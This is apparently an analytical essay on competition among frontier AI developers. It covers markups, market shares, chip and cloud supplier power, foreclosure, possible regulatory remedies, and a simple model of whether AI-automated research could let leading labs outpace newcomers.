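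OpenAI has begun to look for other sources of revenue and has started testing ads in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, a low-priced plan. Anthropic responded with a Super Bowl commercial promising to keep Claude ad-free. Competition should discipline quality in this way, with a rival using a company's unpopular change to win its users, but OpenAI does not seem to have lost much.

### Is this effective competition?

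The three facts Jones cited for the lobby group CCIA come from a study CCIA commissioned from the consultancy RBB Economics. CCIA's *Generative AI* (2026) presents RBB's conclusions that the evidence up to October 2026 is "consistent with effective competition" and that governments should stay vigilant instead of intervening broadly in advance. An industry-funded study can still be right, so it is fairer to compare its evidence with the accounts and market shares.

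AI prices are plunging, which is RBB's first piece of evidence. But at Anthropic, the cost of serving customers fell much further relative to revenue, and the markup rose from about 1.14 to 6.8.

Market leaders also keep being overtaken. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales to businesses, and it could lose that lead just as quickly because its contracts bind customers so little. But by Menlo's count, the two companies' combined share of business spending on models rose from 67% to 86% in a year, so the lead is moving among a shrinking group of companies.

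The claim that start-ups win most of the new revenue from applications depends on who counts as a start-up. Menlo reports that companies built around AI have 96% of the $34 billion market for AI coding tools. That figure must include the leading developers' own coding agents, whose sales rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, raising their share of the market from roughly a fifth to about 70%. Other companies' sales rose 2.9-fold, to $10 billion. If RBB also counts OpenAI and Anthropic as start-ups, much of this entry consists of the leading developers moving into their customers' business.

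RBB's case for effective competition is stronger if the term means only that companies fight hard for customers and lose sales when they fall behind. Anthropic spends everything it earns trying to stay ahead, and OpenAI spends more than it earns. The case is weak if effective competition means that rivals hold prices near the cost of supply. Almost none of the pressure comes from newcomers, since all developers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive about 5% of what businesses spend on direct access to models.

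Whether vigilance is enough depends on why the markup is so high. Anthropic expects to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity over the next few years. If a chip shortage is keeping token prices up, Anthropic's margin on serving customers should shrink as rivals get chips too. If the margin is still near 85% when chips are plentiful and research spending has stopped growing, regulators will have waited several years to learn that Anthropic can charge what it likes.

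## Do chip and cloud suppliers decide who can enter?

Almost every newcomer in AI has to buy or rent compute from a few much larger companies, several of which sell their own models. Even leaders such as Anthropic depend on these suppliers. A supplier might keep a newcomer out, or let it in and take most of the profit. Taking the profit would harm customers less at first than exclusion would, but it would leave investors with little reason to fund the next newcomer.

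### Who profits from an idea that others can copy?

In 1986 the economist David Teece explained why firms that innovate often earn less from their innovations than others do. One factor is appropriability, or how well the innovator can stop others from copying what it knows. The other is complementary assets, the things a firm needs to turn that knowledge into a product people will buy, such as factories, sales networks or a trusted brand. If copying is easy, competition drives down the profit on the innovation, and the money goes to whoever owns complementary assets that are hard to replace. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of synthetic insulin. The patents on its formulation expired more than two decades ago, but Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still have considerable market power because of their brands and distribution.

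Azoulay and colleagues find that patents are of little use in generative AI. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and patent law often treats software methods as abstract ideas, which cannot be patented. Secrecy works better, because much of the skill in training a model comes from trial and error and a developer can keep its parameter file private. But parameters can leak, as those of Meta's Llama model did in March 2023, when they appeared on the internet forum 4chan about a week after Meta began taking requests for access. Outsiders produced several improved versions within a month. Of the language models that start-ups and academic groups introduced by the end of that year, 30% were derived from Llama.

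The leak did not stop customers from adopting closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Azoulay and colleagues therefore expect six complementary assets to protect the leaders better than secrecy does: computing infrastructure, the capacity to serve users, safety and governance procedures, tests of model quality, private training data, and user feedback. They predicted that large technology companies would control these assets tightly and confine newcomers to building applications, as happened with smartphones.

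Control of hardware has not so far determined which AI developers lead, but it has been a better guide to who profits. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI, yet by Menlo's count they receive 86% of what businesses spend on direct access to models. Google receives 9%, although Epoch AI estimates that it held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. Nvidia earns a margin of about 75% on its chips, while Anthropic made an operating loss in the first half of 2026. Still, Anthropic could not charge several times what its tokens cost if its best models were easy to copy. Its position is stronger than that of the innovator in Teece's easy-to-copy case, but it spends the proceeds on compute and staff.

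### How concentrated are chips and cloud services?

Nvidia's market share depends on what one counts. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts it at about 90% of AI accelerators, the chips that do the heavy computing. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts it at about 60% of AI computing power. The second figure is probably lower because it includes chips that Google and Amazon design and mostly use themselves.

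A top Nvidia chip sells for about $30,000, Huxiu reports, and Nvidia's 75% margin is about 20 points higher than its closest competitor's. At that margin, the chip costs about $7,500 to supply. To finish a training run of 10^26 operations in three months, a newcomer would need about 32,000 of these chips, if each performed like an H100. It would pay $960 million for them, including $720 million in margin for Nvidia. If Nvidia earned its competitor's 55% margin, the same chips would cost about $530 million.

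Margins like that attract new entrants to the chip market too. About 150 companies are working on more than 200 designs, and Google and Amazon have started selling their chips to outsiders. OpenAI is developing one with the chip company Broadcom. AMD's data-centre sales more than doubled in a year, to $6.7 billion a quarter. Nvidia's data-centre sales reached $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026). Nvidia's long relationship with TSMC also secures its place in the most advanced factories, so a newcomer with a better design may still struggle to get it made.

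The cloud market is less concentrated than the market for models. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% of the $168 billion that businesses spent on cloud services in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined share fell one point over the year to 61%, with Google gaining three points and Amazon losing three. SpaceX has 3%, and Anthropic and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, have 2% each. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of about 1,360, equivalent to a market of seven equal firms, compared with two and a half for direct sales of models to businesses.

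However, cloud spending includes ordinary computing, such as running a company's website. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

These companies keep their share by spending on a scale that few others can match. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2025) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that eight large technology companies would invest more than $300 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025. Spending has risen since. Tunguz attributes $60.1 billion of Nvidia's latest quarterly sales to hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies. At that rate, they spend about $240 billion a year on Nvidia equipment, not counting buildings, power and the chips they design themselves.

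Even so, demand has outgrown supply. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) describes all three leading clouds as short of capacity. Memory chips are also scarce, which favours firms that already own processors. Power takes longest to add. OpenAI's compute drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, more than tripling each year on average. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so a developer whose needs keep tripling each year has to order nine times its current capacity two years in advance.

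A newcomer needs only a tiny share of the world's AI chips to train a model. The world has the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and the five best-equipped developers probably use less than half of them, by Epoch AI's estimate. A training run of 10^26 operations spread over a year would occupy 8,000 H100s, or 0.04% of the total. Serving $10 billion worth of customers would take far more. It might require 0.7 gigawatts, enough to run about 640,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio of chips to power in OpenAI's fleet, or 3% of the world's stock. Suppliers therefore have little control over who can train a good model, but a good deal more over who can sell one widely.

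### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

The same company may rent compute to a developer, own shares in it and sell a competing product.

| Supplier | What it sells to developers | Investments in developers | Competing product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud capacity and its own chips | Anthropic, Mirendil | Gemini |
| Amazon | Cloud capacity and its own chips | Anthropic | Ergo |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity | OpenAI | Copilot |
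| SpaceX | Data-centre capacity | Owns xAI | Grok |
| Nvidia | Chips | Mirendil, Flapping Airplanes | No leading model |

Epoch AI reports that SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to both Anthropic and Google, and that Anthropic planned to buy large numbers of Google's chips in 2026. Google also invests in Anthropic, rents it data-centre capacity and competes with it.

In these arrangements, a supplier's investment can come back to it as revenue. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a start-up that agrees to spend it all on the investor's cloud. If that capacity costs $3 billion to supply, the cloud company gets shares worth $5 billion for $3 billion, while an ordinary investor would pay the full $5 billion. Suppliers can therefore offer newcomers better terms than other investors can, which helps entry, but a newcomer that accepts cannot shop around for cheaper compute.

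Kshirsagar and Chen compare this to the late 1990s, when makers of telecommunications equipment lent their customers billions of dollars to buy it. The sales looked like real demand until the customers failed and defaulted on the loans. The comparison is weaker for Anthropic, whose revenue now exceeds its compute bill, than for a lab with no product.

Nvidia has its own reason to help newcomers. Its largest customers are developing chips to replace Nvidia's, and the top four or five have accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. The other $47.5 billion of its latest quarterly sales went to companies that Tunguz describes as building no competing chips, including frontier laboratories and neoclouds, young cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. Many of these customers can buy only with Nvidia's financial backing. Nvidia recently tightened its terms,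 and these customers' share of its sales slipped from 45.3% to 44.1% in a quarter. The change is too small to prove much, but it illustrates how ending that backing would make Nvidia more dependent on customers that want to replace its chips.

### What long contracts open and close

Anthropic has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud capacity, according to Kahn. Of that, $389.9 billion is with Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), SpaceX and Microsoft. Chip leases bring the total to as much as $750 billion. Tully's figure is $630 billion, so the total depends on which contracts one includes.

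Based on Epoch AI's figures, each gigawatt costs about $8.5 billion a year, so $475 billion would pay for 11 gigawatts for five years, before any profit for the suppliers. OpenAI, the largest user, had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Contracts on this scale helped a company with almost no hardware become the market leader. A cloud company will hesitate to spend $38 billion on a data centre for a single young developer that might no longer exist when the centre opens. If the developer promises to pay whether or not it uses the capacity, the investment becomes safe enough to finance. The contract then adds to the world's supply of chips instead of taking them from another buyer. Because Anthropic buys from four large suppliers, no single one can shut it down.

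The same contract can keep capacity from newcomers when supply can't expand. If TSMC can make only so many advanced chips next year and the leaders have already reserved most of them, a newcomer has to outbid the leaders for the rest or wait. A newcomer that has to buy everything at short notice would also pay the premium that Anthropic paid, but on its whole bill instead of part of it.

Newcomers could sign long contracts too, but suppliers have little reason to trust a promise to spend $10 billion over five years from a laboratory with two dozen staff and no revenue. The risk of default is serious even for Anthropic, because its customers can leave with little notice and it would still owe its suppliers the same amount if its revenue fell by half. A laboratory backed by Google or Meta can draw on its parent's income in a bad year, so dependence on long contracts favours entrants that belong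 to large companies.

### When does it pay to shut a rival out?

Economists call it foreclosure when a company denies rivals the supplies or customers they need. A cloud company could refuse to rent chips to a competing developer or, more subtly, charge it more or give it the newest chips last. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Gail Slater, former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, worries about a dominant cloud company favouring its own AI in these ways.

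Cutting off a rival developer costs the supplier a customer, so it is not always worthwhile. Suppose a cloud company earns $2 billion a year renting chips to a developer with $10 billion in annual sales. The cloud company also sells its own model and keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales after serving costs. If it cuts the developer off and a fifth of the developer's customers switch to its model, it gains $1.2 billion and loses $2 billion. It would need to win more than a third of them to come out ahead. If the developer could rent from another cloud, the supplier would lose $2 billion and gain nothing.

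By this reasoning, Google has little to gain from foreclosing Anthropic. If Anthropic's business customers went to the other developers in proportion to their current market shares, Google would get about 20% of them and OpenAI 69%. Google also owns part of Anthropic. At Sacra's valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 10% stake is worth $150 billion, so a supplier that owns shares would lose far more from ruining Anthropic than from losing the rent it collects from the company.

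A chip shortage gives suppliers more reason to cut off rivals. When customers are waiting for every chip, a supplier can refuse one developer and rent the same chips to another at the same price. Foreclosure then costs it nothing, so winning even a few of the rival's customers makes it worthwhile. The rival is also less likely to find capacity elsewhere. A small newcomer is more exposed than Anthropic because it has fewer suppliers and nobody would lose $150 billion if it failed.

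Nvidia gains less from favoring particular developers because it can collect its margin from all of them. A chip supplier with that much market power does better when many developers bid for its chips. It is tempted instead to shut out other chip companies by making sure that the software that developers use works best on Nvidia hardware. That would harm AI newcomers indirectly by keeping chips expensive.

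### Would a bust let newcomers in?

Spending this much may be a mistake. Kshirsagar and Chen cite an estimate by the consultancy Bain that by 2030 AI companies will fall $800 billion a year short of the revenue they need. Kshirsagar and Chen put the gap above $1.5 trillion because they think chips last only one to three years, while companies spread the cost over five or six. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year if it lasts six years and $10,000 a year if it lasts three. If chips do last only one to three years, reported profits are too high, and the companies can charge low prices while customers are choosing which of them to rely on.

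After the telecommunications crash of 2001, newcomers could buy long-lived networks at very low prices. Kshirsagar and Chen argue that an AI bust would not give newcomers the same help because the chips would soon be useless. They cite an unnamed Google architect who said heavily used chips last three years at most. Nvidia's newer systems also answer requests four to five times faster than the H100, so a token costs about five times as much on the older chip.

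That conclusion is too strong, because a one-gigawatt data centre costs only about $0.9 billion a year to run once it has been paid for. A newcomer would need five old centres to match the output of a new one. If it could take them over for almost nothing, running all five would cost $4.5 billion a year, about half the yearly cost of the new one. Old chips would be worth having for as long as they worked. If many failed within three years, the newcomer would have little time to benefit, though the buildings and power connections would last much longer. A bust would also be likely to lower the price of new chips, and Nvidia's margin is large enough to allow big cuts.

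A crash would make compute cheap, but investors who fund AI laboratories would retreat at the same time, so it is unclear who would still have the money to buy it. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a crash like the railroad crashes, unless regulators act first. This could happen to Anthropic. If it could not pay for the computing capacity it has contracted, that capacity would go back to its suppliers, which could rent it to newcomers or use it for their own models. As large creditors, the suppliers would also be well placed to buy what was left of the company.

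But the dominant firms might be short of cash themselves. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that large technology companies had long paid for AI infrastructure out of their revenues, and that the financing has since become riskier and more opaque. In *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff describes falling free cash flow and a shrinking group of lenders, and opposes any bailout. A bailout would also affect entry, because it would keep the incumbents' capacity off the second-hand market.

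In October 2025, Kshirsagar and Chen expected models to stop improving much, and thought the incumbents' customers would stay even if better alternatives appeared. Since then, models have kept improving and customers have proved fairly mobile. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business sales partly because companies could move work between suppliers. If customers stay this mobile, a bust would threaten competition far more by reducing the number of developers than by trapping customers.

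### What competition authorities have looked at

In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The deals gave the cloud companies shares, some rights over the developers' decisions and a promise that the developers would spend much of the invested money on their cloud services. The staff thought the deals could make it harder for the developers to switch clouds and for other companies to get compute and engineers. The cloud companies could also learn technical and commercial secrets about developers they compete with.

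Britain's competition authority examined the same three partnerships and concluded that none counted as a merger it could review. Its separate inquiry into cloud services found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power and that customers faced obstacles to switching providers. That November the European Commission began investigating whether to bring both companies' cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rules for dominant platforms.

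Attention has since moved towards chips. Bologa describes a Justice Department inquiry into Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. The fear is that Nvidia would steer the site's users towards its own chips. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to all hardware, but ten civil-society groups have asked European authorities to investigate. The price is 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million, so Nvidia must expect to gain more than the site's current sales. But investors pay such multiples for many AI companies, so the price alone doesn't show that Nvidia intends to exclude anyone.

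The FTC is also reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses central processor designs to other chip companies and has begun to compete with them in data centres. This is closer to a textbook case of foreclosure, because Arm could sell more of its own chips by withholding designs that its customers cannot easily replace.

### Which remedies would help a newcomer?

Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, wants policymakers to act before the market settles. He identifies four points where incumbents can squeeze rivals: compute, data, models and distribution. The available remedies address different barriers, and some wouldn't help a developer that can't afford to train a model.

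Merger review can stop a supplier or a leader from buying a firm that might have become a rival. But many merger laws use revenue to decide which deals to review, and promising AI companies often have little. EU authorities normally review a deal only if at least two of the firms each have more than €250 million of sales in the EU, and Hugging Face falls well below that. Nvidia has challenged the EU's review of its earlier purchase of the Israeli start-up Run:ai, which also fell below the threshold, and the EU's top court is due to rule in December 2026. A looser threshold would catch more such deals but make it harder for founders to sell their companies, and the prospect of a sale is one reason investors back them.

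Interoperability rules make it cheaper to move between clouds. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on one cloud and would have to spend $300 million to move its data and adapt its software. Over a two-year contract, its supplier can charge up to 15% more than a rival without losing it. If common standards cut the cost of moving to $50 million, the limit falls to 2.5%. From January 2027, EU law will ban the fees that cloud companies charge customers for switching. But getting the most from a chip often takes software written for that chip, and no rule on fees will change that. In a shortage, the rival cloud may also have no capacity to rent out.

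A duty to supply developers on equal terms would directly address foreclosure, but it is hard to enforce when a supplier serves its own laboratory. If Google charged both Anthropic and its own researchers $2 per chip-hour, the charge would be a real expense for Anthropic but an internal transfer for Google. In a shortage, a regulator would also have to decide who goes without. Capping the price would make the shortage worse, because cloud companies would have less reason to build more capacity.

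Public compute lowers the capital that a newcomer needs for training. A government cluster of 20,000 H100s could supply about 175 million chip-hours a year, enough for two and a half training runs of 10^26 operations. Anthropic had about 60 times as many chips at the end of 2025, so the cluster could not support a leader's experiments, let alone serve its customers, but it could support a follower. If a public laboratory trained a model a year behind the frontier and gave it away, cloud companies could compete to run it, which would limit what the leaders could charge for ordinary work. However, officials would have to choose who gets the chips, and they might favour well-connected firms over promising ones.

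Azoulay and colleagues suggest trustworthy government tests as a cheaper option. These would help a newcomer prove that its model is good, which is hard when every developer claims to lead some ranking. They would also make some models look worse. In one comparison on kidney-medicine exam questions, open-weight models that looked competitive on public rankings did far worse than the leading closed models.

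Separation goes furthest, because a cloud company barred from selling models would have no rivals to shut out. Corrigan's history of AT&T offers some support. A 1956 settlement with the US government kept the company out of industries beyond telecommunications and made it license more than 7,800 patents free of charge. Follow-on innovation in other fields rose by about 15%, and small and medium-sized companies accounted for a significant share of it. But that increase came from opening the patents, so it is weaker evidence on the effect of keeping AT&T out of other businesses. In AI, separation would also remove competitors. Google, Amazon and SpaceX all fund their models partly with income from other businesses, and few independent laboratories could take their place.

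Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, worry about the layer above chips and cloud, where model developers supply companies whose applications they also compete with. When Anthropic launched a rival legal product, Spellbook could switch to OpenAI's models, which were good enough to replace Claude. Two companies take 86% of business spending on models, so an application firm that falls out with both has few other suppliers.

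## Could AI that does AI research put the leaders out of reach?

A newcomer with enough money can buy or rent chips, but the leading developers may be building models good enough to do AI research, an advantage that nobody will sell. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems help build their own successors.

The argument that automating AI research will end competition from newcomers depends on each of four steps. Better models speed up research. The leading developers have the best models before anyone else, so their research speeds up first. Faster research gives them still better models, so their lead keeps growing. Eventually the lead is too wide for any newcomer to close, however much it spends.

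Chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a statement that the top companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress. Korinek and Vipra point out that if models could do any cognitive work, their market would be the whole economy, and the companies controlling that market would gain political and social power as well as profit.

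### Do better models speed up research?

The best public evidence comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research across the whole process, from idea to finished model. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people were still involved.

AI's share of the coding had grown quickly by then. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), which cites the same report, AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code, and the share of code changes made largely with AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. Meanwhile, Google's internal measure of its models' capabilities kept rising at a steady rate, according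 to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). If AI's share of the coding doubled in five months and progress did not visibly speed up, writing code was probably not what limited research.

Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that he told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in the laboratory's improved standing against its rivals. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that he did not claim the process runs without people.

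Both accounts can be true. Kavukcuoglu counts any AI help with designing models, tuning settings, generating training data and fixing bugs, which could matter a great deal even if people stay involved. If improvements get harder to find each year, research would slow down without AI, so a steady pace could hide a large contribution from AI.

Kavukcuoglu's evidence was weaker than it looks, though. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but Faisal describes them as variants that balance speed and depth differently. Releasing four versions of one generation in five weeks doesn't show that Google is reaching the next generation sooner. Google's October finding deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend, but that trend covers the months up to September and is limited evidence of what stronger models will do.

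Anthropic has gone further than Google in public. It warned investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its models help to build better ones, which Mowshowitz reads as its core business plan. A prospectus is not a neutral forecast, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and because the prospect of research that automates itself helps to sell shares. But the warning implies that Anthropic expects its rivals to automate too. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sped up equally, all three would pull away from everybody else, so they could still compete with one another while new entry became impossible.

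The time experiments take may limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with four spent writing code and analysing results and six spent waiting for experiments to run. If AI does the first part ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 weeks, so research is about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that part instantly, the project would still take six weeks. AI could also shorten those six weeks by picking better experiments or finding ways to run them with less compute, but that would be a bigger change than anything Google has reported.

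### How long do the leaders have the best models to themselves?

A developer always has its own model first, because it has to test the model before selling it. Artificial Analysis published scores for Google's model in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) on September 30, when only selected users had access. Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) on October 13 that everyone could use it. Google's own researchers must have had the model more than 13 days before the public did. The leading developers also have stronger models than any they sell.

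The value of this head start depends on its length. If research methods improve sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a 13-day lead means methods about 7% better, a three-month lead 57% better, and a six-month lead about 2.5 times as good. The 93-day lag between the best closed and open-weight models counts only public models, so if the leaders had each model in-house for three months before selling it, followers would be about six months behind.

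A developer that holds a model back gives up revenue and may lose customers to a rival that has released its best work. A developer with rivals close behind therefore can't wait long. One that was far ahead could keep its best model to itself for a year and still sell the best product on the market. A wide lead would therefore let a developer keep models secret with less loss of revenue and customers, and that secrecy would help it extend its lead.

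Once a leader releases a model, the head start mostly disappears, because followers can use the model for their own research. Mirendil already does this with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The leaders could refuse to sell to companies that want to replace them, or sell a version that is worse at AI research than the one their own staff use. A newcomer would then have to rely on open-weight models.

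### A simple model of the gap

Suppose there is one leader and one follower. Capability here means how good a developer's methods are, so a developer with twice the capability needs half as much compute for the same result. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured all of them.

The leader's capability grows at a rate g. The follower grows at its own rate h, plus an extra amount from ideas that reach it from the leader. This extra amount is s × G, where G is the gap and s measures how fast ideas leak. The gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the follower's, so it is 0 when they are equal and about 0.7 when the leader is twice as good. The gap therefore changes at the rate

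g − h − s × G,

and it stops changing when

G = (g − h) / s.

Suppose g is 1.8 a year, or about sixfold growth, and h is 0.9. The follower would then improve about 2.5-fold a year on its own.

| | Ideas leak fast (s = 3) | Ideas leak slowly (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap once it settles | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Leader's methods compared with the follower's | 1.35 times as good | 6 times as good |
| Follower's lag | 2 months | 1 year |

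When the gap is wider than its long-run level, it shrinks, because a follower that is far behind has more to learn. A follower therefore needs no special talent to stay in the race, but it does need ideas to keep reaching it. If they arrive a sixth as fast, its lag is six times as long.

Researchers have mostly measured lags of three to seven months for open-weight models, which would correspond to an s between about 0.9 and 2 if the other numbers were right. If s were 2, a crackdown on distillation that halved the leaks would double the lag from three months to six.

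However fast the leader improves, the follower's lag in years, (1 − h/g) / s, can never exceed 1/s, which is four months when s is 3. But a faster leader improves more in those four months. A leader growing at a rate of 1.8 a year gets 1.8 times better in that time, while one growing at 7 a year gets ten times better. A lag of only a few months is therefore weak reassurance if progress is speeding up.

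### When the gap never settles

So far, g has stayed fixed, but according to the self-improvement argument, it rises as the leader's models get better. In that case, the gap still moves towards (g − h) / s, but that value rises with g, so the gap never stops growing.

Suppose the leader starts at a growth rate of 1.8, and each rise of 1 in the logarithm of its capability adds 0.5 to that rate. The follower's own rate stays at 0.9 regardless of its capability, and ideas leak fast, with s at 3.

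| Years from now | Leader's growth rate | Leader's methods compared with the follower's | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.35 times as good | 2.0 months |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.7 times as good | 2.3 months |
| 2 | 4.9 | 3.0 times as good | 2.9 months |
| 3 | 8.1 | 7.4 times as good | 3.2 months |

The follower's lag grows by only about five weeks in three years, while its methods go from slightly worse to seven times worse.

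The assumption that only the leader benefits is harsh on followers, whose models can speed up their research too, from a lower starting point. If the follower's own rate also rises by 0.5 for each unit of its capability, the gap again settles, this time at 0.36, so the leader's methods are 1.4 times as good. In general the gap settles when s, the rate at which ideas leak, is larger than this feedback of 0.5. If s is equal to the feedback, the gap grows by 0.9 every year, and if s is smaller, the gap grows faster and faster.

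Compounding at this strength can't last long either. At a growth rate of 8.1, methods get about 3,000 times better in a year, and the supply of chips for experiments would probably prevent that. If the limit on experiments held the speed-up at 1.6, as in the ten-week project, the leader's rate would rise once, from 1.8 to 2.8. With s at 3 and the follower unchanged, the leader's methods would go from 1.35 to 1.9 times as good as the follower's, and the gap would settle there. The wider gap would hurt followers but wouldn't put the leader out of reach.

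### Will ideas keep leaking?

People take ideas with them when they change jobs. Korinek and Vipra recount that a group of employees left OpenAI because they disagreed with its increasingly commercial direction, and founded Anthropic. Former employees of the leading laboratories also founded many of the other newer ones.

Staff can also move towards the leaders. According to the newsletter Turing Post, Google put John Jumper, who won a Nobel prize for its protein-folding system AlphaFold, on a team working to catch up in coding. Within months Jumper left for Anthropic and took two colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel. Nearly a quarter of AlphaFold's original authors have left Google. Such moves help a leader that can pay more and that researchers expect to win, and a newcomer gains only when people choose it over Anthropic.

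Automation could also make it harder for new entrants to gain knowledge by hiring researchers from the leaders. Researchers who run experiments themselves remember what failed and why. If agents run thousands of experiments overnight, much of that knowledge sits in the company's records and model parameters, which stay behind when a researcher leaves. That researcher would take a smaller share of the laboratory's knowledge than one who left in 2023.

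Published research is more open to everyone, and agents make it more useful. An agent can read a paper and try to reproduce the method on a small model, which might have taken a small team weeks. That raises s for any follower with enough compute to run the tests. It also raises h, because a few people with agents can now do what used to need a large group. The benefit depends on the leaders continuing to publish, and they have less reason to if each method helps them find the next one.

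Compute limits how fast a leader can pull ahead, but it limits followers more because they have less of it. The News International reports that Alphabet plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. If experiments are the bottleneck, the leaders are safe from newcomers because they can pay for more experiments.

### Have earlier leads grown?

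OpenAI's early lead with GPT-4 is the closest thing to a test of whether doing research with better AI puts a leader out of reach. OpenAI could use the best model in its own work for about a year, but Anthropic overtook it in early 2024. Over the next seven months, OpenAI, then Anthropic again, then Google took the top score on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

This counts against the idea that a lead always feeds on itself. But GPT-4 could only write pieces of code and could not run a research project, so OpenAI's head start helped its research little. The episode is evidence about how easily ideas leaked at the time, but we can't use it to predict how strong the feedback will be once models can run experiments on their own.

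Google caught up with OpenAI in 2026 after falling far behind, even though models were already doing a good share of the coding at the leading developers. Before Argon, Google had not released a large closed model for over seven months. Its previous one, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 30 on Artificial Analysis' index, and Argon scored 53, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Few newcomers could repeat this. Google had its own chips, an enormous budget and thousands of researchers. Decrypt reports that Google credited Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. Argon also needed about 62,000 output tokens per test task, compared with 27,000 for Astra. That difference matters more when models do research, because a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run fewer agents if each needs more tokens.

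### Would a wide lead make entry hopeless?

Even if the leader's advantage kept growing, followers would still hold down prices for routine work, and newcomers could enter that market with modest models. The leader would escape competition first in work where extra ability is worth most, such as designing drugs or finding flaws in software, and then in each new kind of work that its models were the first to do.

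The leader might also stop selling its best model and compete with its customers instead. A company with a model that could design better drugs than anyone else might earn more by owning the drugs. A follower's cheaper tokens would then restrain the leader even less, because the leader would no longer be selling tokens.

An outsider's remaining hope would be to find a design that needs far less compute, which would make the leader's advantage in improving today's designs less useful. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that a breakthrough could put one laboratory far ahead of its competitors. That laboratory could be an outsider. But a leader with thousands of capable agents can explore many approaches at once, so it would probably find such a design first, unless the outsider had a reason to look somewhere that nobody else was looking.

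### What would show a widening lead?

The usual measure is how many months rivals trail the leader, but that number could stay nearly flat while the leader moved out of reach, as in the second table. Researchers should also measure how much better the leader's models are than rivals' at the same date, using tests hard enough that the best models don't all score near 100%.

Current indexes may be too imprecise to detect a widening lead. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2, with an uncertainty range from 120.8 to 130.1. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points. The best Google model 18 months after GPT-4 scored 6.5 points above it, a gap smaller than the width of GPT-4's uncertainty range. A lead would have to widen substantially over several releases before an index like this could show it with any confidence.

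Separating better methods from more compute would also help. If the leader's methods began to improve tenfold a year while the followers' improved sixfold, that would be strong evidence of a feedback loop that the followers don't share. A lead that came only from tripling the research budget would be due to spending instead.

The developers could test AI's effect on research directly. A laboratory could give half its teams the newest internal model and the other half the previous one, then count the improvements each half found over three months. If the teams with the newest model found twice as many, and their advantage grew with each generation of models, the first step of the argument would be well supported. Google's finding of no significant acceleration is useful, but it is based on a trend, which can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in the same months.

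Outsiders also need to know when a developer's staff began using each model. The developer could publish that date, even if it released the model months later. The time between first internal use and public sale is the leader's private head start, and a rise from one month to six would be an early warning that no public ranking would show. People outside a laboratory also cannot now tell how long a new method stays secret before a rival starts to use it.

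## Does competition restrain anything besides price?

Customers can leave a developer because its model makes mistakes, it mishandles their data, or they think its research is dangerous. This pressure restrains the developer only if customers can see what it does and are themselves harmed by it, and if at least one rival behaves differently and is easy to switch to.

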